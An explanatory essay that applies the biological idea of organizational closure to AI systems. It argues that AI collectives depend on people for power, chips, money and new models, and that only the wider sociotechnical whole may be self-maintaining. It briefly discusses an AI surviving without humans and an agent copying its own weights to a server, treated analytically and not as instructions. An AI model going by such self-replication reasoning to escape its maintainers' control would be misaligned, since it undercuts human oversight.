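# Whether AI systems are self-maintaining only together with the labs, users and markets that sustain them

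## What closure is and why it is used as a test of agency

A system has organizational closure when its own activity produces and maintains the parts that make that activity possible. Theoretical biologists developed the idea during the twentieth century to distinguish living cells from everything else that matter and energy flow through. Some cognitive scientists also use it as a test of agency. They hold that an agent must keep itself going, as a bacterium does and a thermostat does not.

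AI systems are a harder case. Programs built on large language models look like agents because they carry out long tasks, operate other software and correct some of their own mistakes. But engineers repair these programs, customers and investors pay for them, and the companies that own them replace them with newer ones. So an AI collective (a group of interacting AI agents, not including the people and firms that run them) may fail the closure test, while the sociotechnical whole (the AI systems together with the developers, suppliers, users and investors that sustain them) may pass. Whether this is right depends on exactly what closure is, and a cell is the clearest example.

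### A cell that does its own repairs

A cell's enzymes are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, including those that make the fatty molecules of its outer membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close together. Without it, they would drift apart and the reactions would nearly stop. Enzymes and membranes both wear out, and the cell itself replaces them, using machinery it also built.

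The cell still takes in sugar and gives off waste, and it dies if the sugar supply stops. The psychologist Jean Piaget wrote in 1967 that living things are open to matter and energy but closed in their organization. "Closed" here means that a system makes and repairs its own parts, even if matter and energy cross its boundary. Drawing electricity from outside therefore doesn't rule out closure for a data centre, just as drawing sugar from outside doesn't rule it out for a cell. Closure depends on who builds and repairs the equipment that uses the electricity.

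### Processes, constraints and time scales

The most usable version of closure comes from *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015), which divides what goes on in an organism into processes and constraints.

A process is a change or flow of matter, energy or data, such as a chemical reaction or a training run. (Montévil and Mossio have physical and chemical changes in mind; the data come in when one applies the idea to AI.) A constraint is something that channels a process while staying unchanged by it over the time considered. More formally, take a process in which A turns into B. Then C is a constraint on that process, at a time scale τ, if two things hold:

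- At τ, the process goes differently under the influence of C than without it, as far as B is concerned.
- At τ, those aspects of C that make the difference stay the same throughout the process.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. Without them, oxygen would merely diffuse through the body. The vessels deliver it to the neighbourhood of every cell, and their layout does not change in the time oxygen takes to get from the lungs to the tissues, although it does change over much longer periods as new vessels grow. An enzyme is briefly altered when it binds to the molecule it works on, but it returns to its original state by the end of the reaction. Because it later decays, it is a constraint only at the time scale of the reaction. This time scale, τ, is the pace of the process, not its total duration. A bacterium may digest milk sugar indefinitely, but the relevant τ is the time its enzyme needs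 to digest a given quantity.

It also follows that a constraint supplies no matter or energy to the process, since doing so would deplete it. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which seems to give the blood its push. They say the push comes from chemical energy in the muscle cells, which the heartbeat uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture (its chambers, fibres and electrical wiring), which remains after the beat.

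The weights of a language model (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds to a text) fit this definition well. They shape every answer, and answering does not change them. During a training run, however, the weights do change, and the training code and the chips are the constraints. Whether something is a constraint or a product can therefore depend on the time scale.

### Dependence and closure

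Constraints wear out and must be repaired or replaced. One constraint depends on another when the second channels a process that produces the features the first needs to work. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and on messenger RNA, which carries a copy of the instructions the ribosomes follow. Assembling the enzyme doesn't use up the ribosomes or the messenger RNA.

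The dependence is direct if, for at least one of those aspects, no later production step comes between the aspect and what it depends on. An enzyme, for example, is made in several steps. Its final folded shape depends directly on the proteins that help to fold it at the end and only indirectly on the messenger RNA, but the number of enzyme molecules depends directly on the messenger RNA.

With that, Montévil and Mossio can define closure of constraints. A set of constraints is closed if, for every member of the set:

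1. the member depends directly on at least one other member, and
2. at least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly.

They normally use "closure" to mean "strict closure", which adds the condition that the set cannot be split into two sets that are each closed. Without this condition, two cells on opposite sides of the world would count as one closed system.

Here is a crude cell with three constraints. A real one has a great many, and most of them depend on several others.

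| Constraint | What it channels | What it depends on | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | The assembly of enzymes | Membrane | Enzymes |
| Enzymes | The making of membrane molecules | Ribosomes | Membrane |
| Membrane | The concentration of raw materials, without which no ribosomes form | Enzymes | Ribosomes |

Each member has another member listed in both of the last two columns, so the set is closed. It is also strictly closed, because no smaller part of it is closed on its own. If the set contained only enzymes and ribosomes, for instance, nothing in it would maintain the ribosomes.

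If the cell sits in a glass dish and leaves a trail of slime, neither the dish nor the slime belongs to the closed set, because the cell does nothing to maintain the dish and the slime does nothing to maintain the cell. Montévil and Mossio give a diagram of this kind, in which only three of five constraints are closed, and conclude that closure does not mean independence. A closed system can rely on any number of outside constraints that it did not make.

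Next, suppose the cell loses the ability to form ribosomes and a technician injects them. The ribosomes no longer depend on any member of the set, so they drop out. The enzymes then have no support from inside the set, so they drop out too, and then so does the membrane. In a simple loop like this, supplying one member from outside breaks closure for the whole set. Counting the technician as a member restores closure only if she in turn depends on something in the set, for example because she lives on what the cells produce.

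Time scales also matter to closure. Let *r*, *e* and *m* be the time scales at which ribosomes, enzymes and the membrane act as constraints. Subtracting the time scale of the constraint that maintains each one from its own gives *r* − *m* for the ribosomes, *e* − *r* for the enzymes and *m* − *e* for the membrane. These differences add up to zero, so unless all three time scales are equal, at least one difference is positive and at least one is negative. Montévil and Mossio state as a general property of closure that somewhere in the loop a fast process maintains a slow constraint, and somewhere a slow process maintains a fast one. Observing closure therefore requires a period long enough to include the slowest repairs. For an AI system, that might be the lifetime of a chip rather than the length of a conversation.

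A cycle of processes can lack closure of constraints, and Montévil and Mossio conclude that the water cycle does. Seas evaporate into clouds, clouds fall as rain, rain fills rivers, and rivers run back to the sea. Each of these turns into the next, and none stays unchanged while it channels another, as a constraint would. The water cycle does not maintain the things that do channel the water, such as the shape of the land.

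### Two older versions

*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of closure back through cybernetics to the paradoxes of self-reference in mathematical logic. It sorts the rival accounts according to what is closed in each.

In autopoiesis (from the Greek for "self-making"), closure applies to a system's operations. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed in the early 1970s that a living thing is a network of production processes that produce the network's own components. Rocks and computers lack this property. Montévil and Mossio remark that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. They object, however, that autopoiesis leaves unclear which constituents are closed and how the closure fits with the flow of matter and energy, which makes it hard to say why the water cycle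 should not qualify.

For the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, closure applies to an organism's efficient causes. In Aristotle's terms, a thing's material cause is what it comes from, and its efficient cause is what makes it. When an enzyme turns one molecule into another, the starting molecule is the material cause and the enzyme is the efficient cause. But something must also make the enzyme, presumably another catalyst, and something must make that catalyst in turn. Rosen ended this regress by making the chain circular. He held that an organism is a material system that itself produces every efficient cause at work within it.

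Constraints closely resemble Rosen's efficient causes, and Montévil and Mossio present their account as a development of his. They thought his was too abstract to tell a biologist which things in an actual cell are efficient causes, and they meant the two conditions on constraints, with their time scales, to fill that gap. Rosen also claimed that no computer program could fully capture a system closed in his sense. Rubin and colleagues defend a version of this claim and acknowledge that it is disputed. If this claim is true, the computation an AI performs could not by itself make it closed. Closure of constraints depends on what maintains what, not on computability, so one can apply the test to a server and an engineer as easily as to an enzyme and a ribosome.

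### What closure has to do with agency

The step from biology to agency comes from *Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by the cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. The paper starts from ordinary usage, in which an agent is "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in some environment. It derives three conditions for minimal agency from this usage, and holds that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient.

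Individuality means that a system maintains itself and marks itself off from its surroundings. An observer can draw a line around anything, such as a desk, a lamp and a pen, and call it a workplace, but that system exists only for the observer. If every system needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on. So an agent must draw its own boundary.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its dealings with its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first try to define this by who supplies the energy, and give up, because a gliding bird lets the wind do the work and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence do no better: for most of the way down, a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in much the same way. What they settle on is modulation. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of its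 environment and *Q* the conditions under which the two interact. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

- d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is some part of *Q*, and the equation holds only for a limited time

The top two lines are symmetrical, since agent and environment each affect the other. Only the last line is asymmetrical, because there the agent's own state changes some of the conditions of the interaction. The diver's muscles do this at the edge of the cliff. Gravity then takes over, but the dive is still something the diver did.

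Normativity means that the system has its own standards of success, so it can fail by those standards rather than an observer's. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from an individual, but they are not actions because they serve none of that person's goals.

The paradigm case of an agent is a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient. It is an individual because it builds and repairs its own body, including its membrane. It steers by changing how often its flagella (the whip-like threads that propel it) reverse their rotation, so it is the source of its movement, which is the asymmetry that agency requires. There is also a standard for its movement, because the sugar feeds the metabolism that keeps it in existence. Agency requires all three conditions. A cell that passively takes up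 water through its membrane is an individual, and the water may benefit it, but the cell is not the source of what happens. Similarly, a kitten warmed by its mother is not the source of the warming. A gas in a container meets none of the conditions, and it is not an individual because its only boundary is the container.

Closure enters the definition of agency through the requirement that an agent be an individual. In their full definition, Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as a network of processes in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and in which any process would run down if cut off from the rest. The first half has the same structure as Montévil and Mossio's definition, but refers to processes instead of constraints. The second half describes precariousness, the condition of a system that decays unless its own activity keeps restoring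 it. Precariousness makes self-maintenance a standard of success. Unlike a stone, which need do nothing to remain a stone, a bacterium falls apart if it stops working, so there is something it ought to do for its own sake. Individuality therefore comes first, because without a self-maintaining system there is nothing for the standard to belong to and nothing to be the source of an action.

Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they allow for self-maintaining networks of habits or of patterns of brain activity. This leaves room to ask whether machines, or combinations of machines and people, can be agents.

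### The argument about AI

Put together, these ideas yield an argument about where to look for agency when AI systems are at work:

1. An agent must be organizationally closed. (Disputed.)
2. AI collectives are not closed, because people and firms outside them maintain them. (Disputed as to degree, and as to future systems.)
3. The maintainers and the AI systems, taken together, are closed. (Disputed.)
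4. So the candidate for agency is the sociotechnical whole.

The dispute over premise 1 is about what the word "agent" is for. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Many programs are agents by that definition, so the argument fails at premise 1. Barandiaran and colleagues object that such definitions rely on words like "perceiving" and "acting", which need as much explanation as "agent" does. They are committed to premise 1, but Montévil and Mossio are not. Montévil and Mossio offer closure as an account of biological organization and do not claim that it is enough to make something an organism, let alone an agent.

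Premise 2 has better support. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) find in *Transforming Agency* that a language model fails the conditions of individuality and normativity outright and that of asymmetry in part. Rubin and colleagues observe that the feedback loops in current AI systems do not regenerate the constraints that make those loops possible. But closure belongs to sets, and a set can have it even if none of its members, such as a single enzyme, maintains itself. A finding about one model therefore does not settle whether a collective of AI agents has closure, which depends on what the agents do for one another.

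Premise 3 looks like the weakest of the three because it needs the dependence to run both ways. The example of the technician and her ribosomes is relevant again here, since engineers plainly maintain AI systems, but it is much less clear that AI systems maintain engineers. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, concede that symbioses and ecosystems might be closed, but call closure beyond the biological realm "highly unlikely". It is debatable whether a whole made up partly of human beings lies beyond that realm. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, is more hopeful, arguing that the approach of Barandiaran and colleagues can show that some systems that merely contain humans, such as groups or people coupled to machines, are autonomous agents.

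Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion needs further support, because each engineer is already a closed system and an agent. The argument must also show that the whole is the smallest closed system containing the AI systems, or give a reason to prefer the largest one. Montévil and Mossio give a reason to prefer the largest. Given the available description, they ascribe closure only to the system that includes all the mutually dependent constraints, and to none of its parts. Taken literally, that rule would also deny closure to the engineers once they belong to a larger closed system. Montévil and Mossio see the same difficulty for organisms that live in symbiosis, and they address it with a graded measure, so that closure is sometimes a matter of degree.

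The conclusion is only that the sociotechnical whole is a candidate for agency. Closure, together with precariousness, would make the whole an individual for which some outcomes count as success and others as failure. But it would not show that the whole, rather than the people and firms inside it, is the source of anything it does.

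## The view that only the sociotechnical whole is closed

Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model fails the condition of individuality because it is not the product of its own activity. They add that its activity does not even directly affect it. A bacterium gets the food that sustains its body by swimming, but a model's answers do not change its weights. Engineers produced those weights in a training run, and other people maintain the computers that the model needs.

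Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text the model is processing, the fixed series of operations that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs, but none of these determines its own boundary.

The model's standards also come from outside. Engineers train the model to minimise a loss function, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones they want. The engineers choose this measure, and the model does not fall apart if it scores badly. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a model can often list the errors in its own answer when asked, but never notices them unprompted. This is now out of date, since newer systems often correct themselves partway through a task. But the engineers who trained those systems also chose what would count as a mistake, so the standards still come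 from outside.

The model partly meets the criterion of interactional asymmetry. A user's prompt starts it, but each word it produces becomes input for the next, so it changes the conditions under which it continues. Developers strengthen this effect when they turn a model into an agent program. Barandiaran and Almendros list five ways to do this: longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and interaction with other agents. Interaction matters most here because it makes a collective. But none of the five involves the model making its own weights or chips. A hundred agents that check one another's work may do more than one agent can, but they all still depend on the same outside maintenance.

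### Why more computing would not help

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that no increase in size would change this. He says an agent must be able to set its own goals, and like Barandiaran and his colleagues, he traces an organism's goals to its self-maintenance. An algorithm's constraints do not build one another. People supply its instructions and computing environment in advance, and these stay fixed however complicated the calculation becomes. So an algorithm has no goals of its own and always acts on behalf of a person or an organisation.

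The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of complexity. A program is computationally complex if the only way to find out what it does is to run every step. A system gets organizational complexity from closure. Language models are computationally very complex, but Jaeger thinks that adding layers, parameters or training texts will never make them organizationally complex.

Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate this circularity. Researchers have simulated self-reproducing patterns on grids of cells that change by simple rules, and written programs whose operations rewrite the program's own rules. But current AI systems do not work this way, and he thinks that even a program that did would lack something that living cells have. In a living cell, genes carry the instructions for enzymes, and enzymes copy and read the genes, so the software, in a sense, builds the hardware that runs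 it. Engineers instead keep a computer's hardware and software as separate as possible, so that one machine can run any program. A program that simulates a cell repairing its membrane does not repair the computer it runs on.

This is a good reason to deny closure to software, but a weaker one to deny it to every possible group of machines, because a group that ran its own chip factories would be building its own hardware, though no such group exists. Hardware and software shape each other over the years, but only through people, as chip designers fit chips to models and developers fit models to chips. Jaeger also predicts that algorithms will never surpass human general intelligence. The argument about closure does not depend on this prediction, since a system could outdo people at every intellectual task and still rely on them to supply spare parts.

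Neither work claims that the larger whole is closed. Jaeger holds that the real agent behind an algorithm is the programmer, designer or data scientist who supplied its goals. Barandiaran and Almendros come closer to claiming closure, since they hold that human labour, written culture and supply chains are part of what a language model is. Establishing closure would also require tracing who maintains AI systems and whether anything the systems do sustains those who maintain them.

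### Repair

Some of the upkeep is needed only every few years, but some has to happen every second, and electricity is the most urgent need. In a post on whether an AI that killed all humans would survive, AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, points out that data centres depend on an external grid, with power plants that people run and countless parts that people replace. If the grid fails, batteries and generators can keep a data centre going for a while, but once these run out, the models stop.

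The chips also need cooling, or they overheat and shut down. Korecki and Carissimo (2026), in *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, give the best conditions for the machines as 18 to 27 degrees Celsius and 40 to 60 per cent humidity. Staff look after the fans, pumps and water supply that keep a building within this range.

A GPU, the chip that trains and runs most AI models, lasts about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. One failed chip hardly matters, because operators can move its work to another while a technician replaces it. But the replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, in which only a few companies can carry out each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, and engineers learn it through apprenticeship, so other organisations have found it hard to copy. If the supply of new chips stopped, a data centre would lose capacity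 year by year until it had too few chips to run a large model.

Software does not wear out, but the things around it change. Engineers, now with help from AI systems, fix bugs, close security holes and adapt programs when an outside service changes. If the fixes stopped, faults would accumulate and the model's connections to its tools would break, even though the model itself stayed the same.

Under the closure test, the grid, the cooling system, the chips and the supporting software are constraints on the running of the model, and people outside the AI collective maintain all of them. Technicians supply nearly everything for an AI collective, whereas the simple three-part cell lost its closure when a technician supplied just one part.

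If all this repair stopped, the running service would end, but the weights would survive for some time, since they are a file. A copy on a disk needs no electricity, and someone with a suitable computer could start the model again years later, whereas nobody can restart a bacterium that has starved and fallen apart. The service, with its machines and staff, is therefore much more precarious than the model, which counts in favour of treating the larger whole as the self-maintaining system.

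### Funding

Technicians, chips and electricity now cost very large sums. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* describes unaudited projections by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from a company presentation that the Financial Times saw in September 2026. OpenAI expects its revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 and to total $840 billion over the five years. It expects to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure, which is more than all of that revenue. After other expenses, it expects to have spent $278 billion more than it took in. It raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026 and, according to these forecasts, is on course to use that up by 2028.

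Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* equates the shortfall to four years of $20 monthly subscriptions from about 290 million people. OpenAI had a little over 50 million consumer subscribers in early 2026. The extra subscribers would also cost money to serve, so the number needed to cover the shortfall would be higher.

Most of this money seems to go into building future models, not running present ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes an earlier set of projections, in which training took nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion for training and running models. The same internal documents, also unaudited, give OpenAI an adjusted gross margin of 33 per cent in 2025, which means that serving customers cost roughly 67 cents per dollar of revenue. On those figures, users could pay to keep the existing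 models running, but not for the successors that OpenAI plans.

Later figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, make users look better able to cover the cost. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026 and listed its shares in November. The half-year figures in the table below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. For the third quarter, revenue and compute spending come from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, and the operating loss comes from Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Half-year and quarterly figures in such filings are normally unaudited.

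| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | about $5 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | about 29% |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |

Anthropic made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but that is a poor guide to whether customers can support the company. About $72.4 billion of the loss arose because notes that investors can exchange for shares rose in value along with the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable and puts its cash flow for the half-year at $3.9 billion.

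Anthropic's planned spending is well above what its customers now pay it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Mint. At that rate, the coming year's commitments would leave about $10 billion for everything else, and the full amount would take about eleven years of revenue. Revenue may well keep growing fast, but Anthropic also raised money by selling shares, and Goldman Sachs analysts do not expect a year of positive free cash flow before 2030. The share sale brought in $107.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to the founders.

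So users alone could probably sustain a developer like Anthropic at its present size, but neither company plans to stay that size. If outside investment stopped, a developer would presumably cut the training of new models first, because its customers already pay for the old ones. Investors can change their minds quickly: shortly before the listing, some lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

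Whether users or investors pay makes no difference to the claim that AI collectives are not closed, since both are outside the collective. It does affect where the boundary of the larger whole lies, and here users and investors overlap. The paying users are largely businesses. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Mint notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Nvidia, AMD and TSMC, which design or make chips, were among the buyers in its private share sale. Some investors worry that such "circular financing" inflates valuations. The circularity is also evidence for the view that the whole is closed, because suppliers support a developer whose purchases support them.

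Outside money does not in itself rule out closure for AI systems, just as outside sugar does not rule it out for a cell, because the developer uses the money up. The constraints are the arrangements that direct the money, such as budgets, supply contracts and voting rights, and people run those. At Anthropic, a company that belongs to the founders' side holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust has the right to elect most of the board, according to Asianet Newsable. An AI collective that earned money, kept it and ordered its own chips would be supplying itself, but others hold the money that today's AI systems earn.

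### Reproduction

A cell divides using machinery it built, whereas a developer has to train a new AI model, and people organise nearly every step.

Staff first gather text, which Barandiaran and Almendros trace to centuries of writing, Wikipedia, shared computer code and millions of conversations on internet forums. OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train GPT-3, an early language model. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts such text well. In fine-tuning, people write or rate sample answers, and further training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. Badly paid contractors do some of this work, sorting the data and helping to keep the model's output acceptable.

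Older models contribute too. A large "teacher" model can write the training material for a smaller "student" model, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 machine-written chains of reasoning for this purpose. The teacher's weights guide the formation of the student's weights without changing, so they fit the definition of a constraint, and to that extent a model depends on its predecessor. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. AI systems also do a growing share of the programming, but people choose the data, write the principles and decide when a training run starts.

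When the training run ends, staff test the new model, and managers decide whether to release it. If they do, the company moves its customers to it and, usually after some notice, stops offering the old model. The company retires the old model because it takes up chips that a better model could use, not because it has worn out.

Users help shape future models. Developers train on forum posts and code that users wrote years ago, and some also train on conversations with current models, where users' settings allow it. Demand probably matters more. Hindustan Times reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, so the company has good reason to make the next Claude better at those tasks. If a developer stopped producing successors, its current models would still answer questions, but customers would gradually move to rivals.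 Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its competitors unless AI helps build better AI.

The developer persists while its models are replaced. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and has sold successive versions of Claude since 2023. In this respect a model is more like an enzyme in a cell than the cell itself. The time scales also fit, since Montévil and Mossio expect a closed system to contain some fast process that maintains a slow constraint. A model that earns money for a year or two helps pay for chips that last five to seven years, and for a company that its owners hope will last much longer.

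Engineers maintain the models, and selling what the models produce maintains the engineers' jobs. This is the best evidence that the dependence is mutual. But the sales do not maintain the engineers themselves in the way that a cell maintains its ribosomes, since the engineers could find work elsewhere. The case for closure is therefore stronger for the job than for the person who holds it.

### The data centre as a body

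Korecki and Carissimo describe much the same arrangement in terms of an organism. They see the data centre as, in many cases, the body that people often think AI lacks. They also see it as part of the working body of capital, by which they mean the whole system of investment and profit that human and machine labour serves. Racks of processors resemble cells that form organs, and the cooling and power systems resemble further organs. The outer wall resembles a membrane because it controls what gets in. Technicians replace the parts one at a time, often with better ones, until perhaps nothing of the original is left.

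Some of these similarities are superficial. A cell makes its own membrane, but builders make the walls of a data centre. Korecki and Carissimo acknowledge this difference, saying that the data centre cannot yet reproduce without people. They ask whether it is a parasite on humanity or a partner, and answer that it must at least offer people something worth its cost.

They are more persuasive about what a data centre's computing does for the data centre. An animal's nervous system helps keep the animal alive, whereas most of a data centre's calculations have nothing to do with the data centre. Drafting a customer's contract, for example, does not cool any chips. But the customer pays for the draft, and the payments keep the building open. "Its price is its life," they write. On this account, the computing helps maintain the machines that carry it out, but only through a market. If there is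 a closed system here, it has to include the buyers.

Korecki and Carissimo also discuss the limits of the comparison with an organism. One difficulty is whether computation amounts to thought. They expect objections from people who believe that biological life is special, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Another difficulty they raise is that a data centre stores the traces of what people have wanted and acts on them, but has no desire of its own. They also point out that an organism has one body, which suits it alone, whereas a program can run in any data centre. This is the "many-body problem" of their title, which makes it hard to say which building is the body of a given AI. They suggest that one might instead treat all the world's connected data centres as a single entity.

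A desire and a body of one's own are close to what Barandiaran and his colleagues call normativity and individuality, so the comparison fails on the same criteria for agency that language models do not meet. Korecki and Carissimo set the question aside because the market puts a price on both human and machine work, whatever either really is. That is enough for comparing costs, but not for identifying an agent. A price reflects what buyers want from a data centre, which is not a standard by which the data centre succeeds or fails for its own sake. If there is such a standard, it belongs to the people who buy, own and run the machines, or to the whole that they and the machines form.

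## The view that AI collectives are partly closed or could become so

The case that no AI collective is closed rests on who supplies its chips, power, money and new models. It treats closure as all or nothing and describes only the present. A defender of AI collectives can reply that closure may come in degrees, so that a collective already has some; that it may exist in the agents' behaviour, even while people supply the machines; or that AI systems may in time take over the maintenance that people now do. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. For example, a group of agents with stable habits may be no nearer to making a chip.

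### Degrees of closure

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build a theory of agency on closure but object to yes-or-no verdicts about it. They argue that the answer depends on what one wants to explain, where one draws the system's boundary and how long one watches. No single experiment can settle it either. Cutting the power to a data centre, for instance, stops everything at once, so it reveals little about which parts maintain which. They propose a procedure with six steps:

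1. State the phenomenon, the time scale and the supposed boundary of the system.
2. Separate the lasting structures from the faster processes they channel, and estimate how quickly each structure decays.
3. Draw a graph of what produces, repairs or modifies what, including everything that comes from outside.
4. Disturb each constraint and check whether the phenomenon changes as the graph predicts.
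5. Interrupt a constraint and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or finds a way round it.
6. Repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries, time scales and divisions into parts.

The outcome is a closure evidence profile, a list of scores (*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) between 0 and 1, one for each constraint. A high score means strong evidence that the constraint matters to the phenomenon, that the system itself regenerates it, and that nobody outside keeps supplying it.

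Suppose some coding agents keep shared notes and write their own tools, but run on a developer's weights and a cloud company's chips and electricity. With invented numbers, their profile might be 0.9 for the notes, 0.6 for the tools, 0.1 for the weights (because older models help to train newer ones), and 0 each for the chips and electricity. The average is 0.32. A system that scored 0.32 on all five would have the same average but no well-supported part. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore want investigators to report the whole list rather than combine it into one number.

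However, the scores measure how strong the evidence is. A score of 0.6 for the tools could mean that the agents do most of the upkeep, or that investigators cannot tell whether the agents do any. So a graded profile does not by itself show that closure is a matter of degree.

Another of their measures comes closer to showing this. It concerns semantic closure, in which a system's symbols help to build the machinery that reads them. Genes do this, since they carry the instructions for the molecules that read genes. Call anything that turns a signal into an effect an interpreter. The semantic closure index is then

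SCI = Σ *W*(*i*) · *N*(*i*) · *F*(*i*) / Σ *W*(*i*)

where the sums run over all the interpreters that the system needs. *W*(*i*) is the importance of interpreter *i* to the system's survival. *N*(*i*) is 1 if processes inside the system maintain the interpreter and 0 if they do not. *F*(*i*) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the system's sensing and control, and otherwise 0. The index runs from 0 to 1, and it does measure how much of the work the system does for itself.

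AI agents would probably score low on this index. When they leave notes for one another, the most important interpreter is the language model that reads the notes, and the notes do not build that model. However many small scripts the agents maintain, the index stays near zero if most of its weight falls on the model. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a present-day AI system can be very skilled yet lack semantic closure and have no survival of its own to protect. They do not think this is permanent, because on their account closure does not depend on what a system is made of.

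On their account, a virus is not autonomous on its own because it cannot regenerate what it needs without a host, but together with the host it takes part in processes that resemble those of an agent. Today's AI collectives may be in much the same position, since they depend on people for their chips.

### How much of itself a factory could make

Engineers had earlier faced the question of degrees of closure as a practical problem. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar materials. The group's report, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that would grow into a full factory able to make its own mass in components every year. The group defined closure as the factory's ability to provide all the materials, parts and assembly techniques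 that its own operation required.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that the study distinguished qualitative, quantitative and throughput closure. A factory has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of part it contains, quantitative closure if it can make enough of each, and throughput closure if it can make them fast enough. If GPUs last five to seven years, an AI collective has to replace between a seventh and a fifth of its chips every year. If its chip plant could not keep up, the collective would shrink, even if it knew how to make every part.

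Freitas and Merkle also divide closure into matter, energy and information. A system has information closure if it can direct its whole construction without outside control. They think computer viruses prove that artificial systems can have complete information closure, since these programs copy themselves without help. But viruses copy themselves onto machines that people built, so they are little evidence that artificial systems can achieve closure in matter or energy.

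The NASA group knew that reproduction becomes trivial if the surroundings supply enough. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot could "reproduce" easily. The group's milestones therefore have the factory copy itself first from finished parts and subassemblies, then from processed feedstock, and then from raw materials alone. An AI agent that copies its weights to a working server is doing something similar to the robot with the fuse, and it falls short even of the first milestone because someone else has built the server.

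Freitas and Merkle cite preliminary studies of space manufacturing which estimated that a factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needs, although those studies concerned factories that did not copy themselves. At 96 per cent, a 100-ton factory would need 4 tons of imports for each copy. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts", by analogy with vitamin C, which people need but cannot make.

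Those 4 tons would include the chips. Freitas and Merkle report that microelectronics come first on everyone's list of vitamin parts for large factories, because a few ounces of microchips take many tons of equipment to produce. They expect molecular-scale manufacturing to change this, but nobody has built such a system. A factory could therefore make 96 per cent of itself by mass and still import every chip it ran on. The comparison with vitamins also understates the gap. The body uses up vitamin C, much as a cell uses up sugar, whereas a chip is a constraint, and a closed system would have to maintain its own constraints.

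A system can be partly closed in NASA's sense, and an AI collective that ran its own cooling and made its own server racks would be more closed than today's collectives are. But the closure percentage measures how much help a system needs, and it is a poor guide to how long the system would last without help. A data centre that could replace everything except its chips would still stop when the chips wore out.

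Freitas and Merkle cite existing industry as proof that complete closure is possible, since the factories of the United States can evidently, taken together, produce more factories. Some critics object that this economy includes people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that builds all its own structure counts as self-replicating, whoever controls it. That may be a good definition of replication, but it does not help show that the machines achieve closure of constraints, because the people who run and repair them are among the constraints. The example is therefore better evidence about a whole that includes people than about machines alone.

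### Closure through habits

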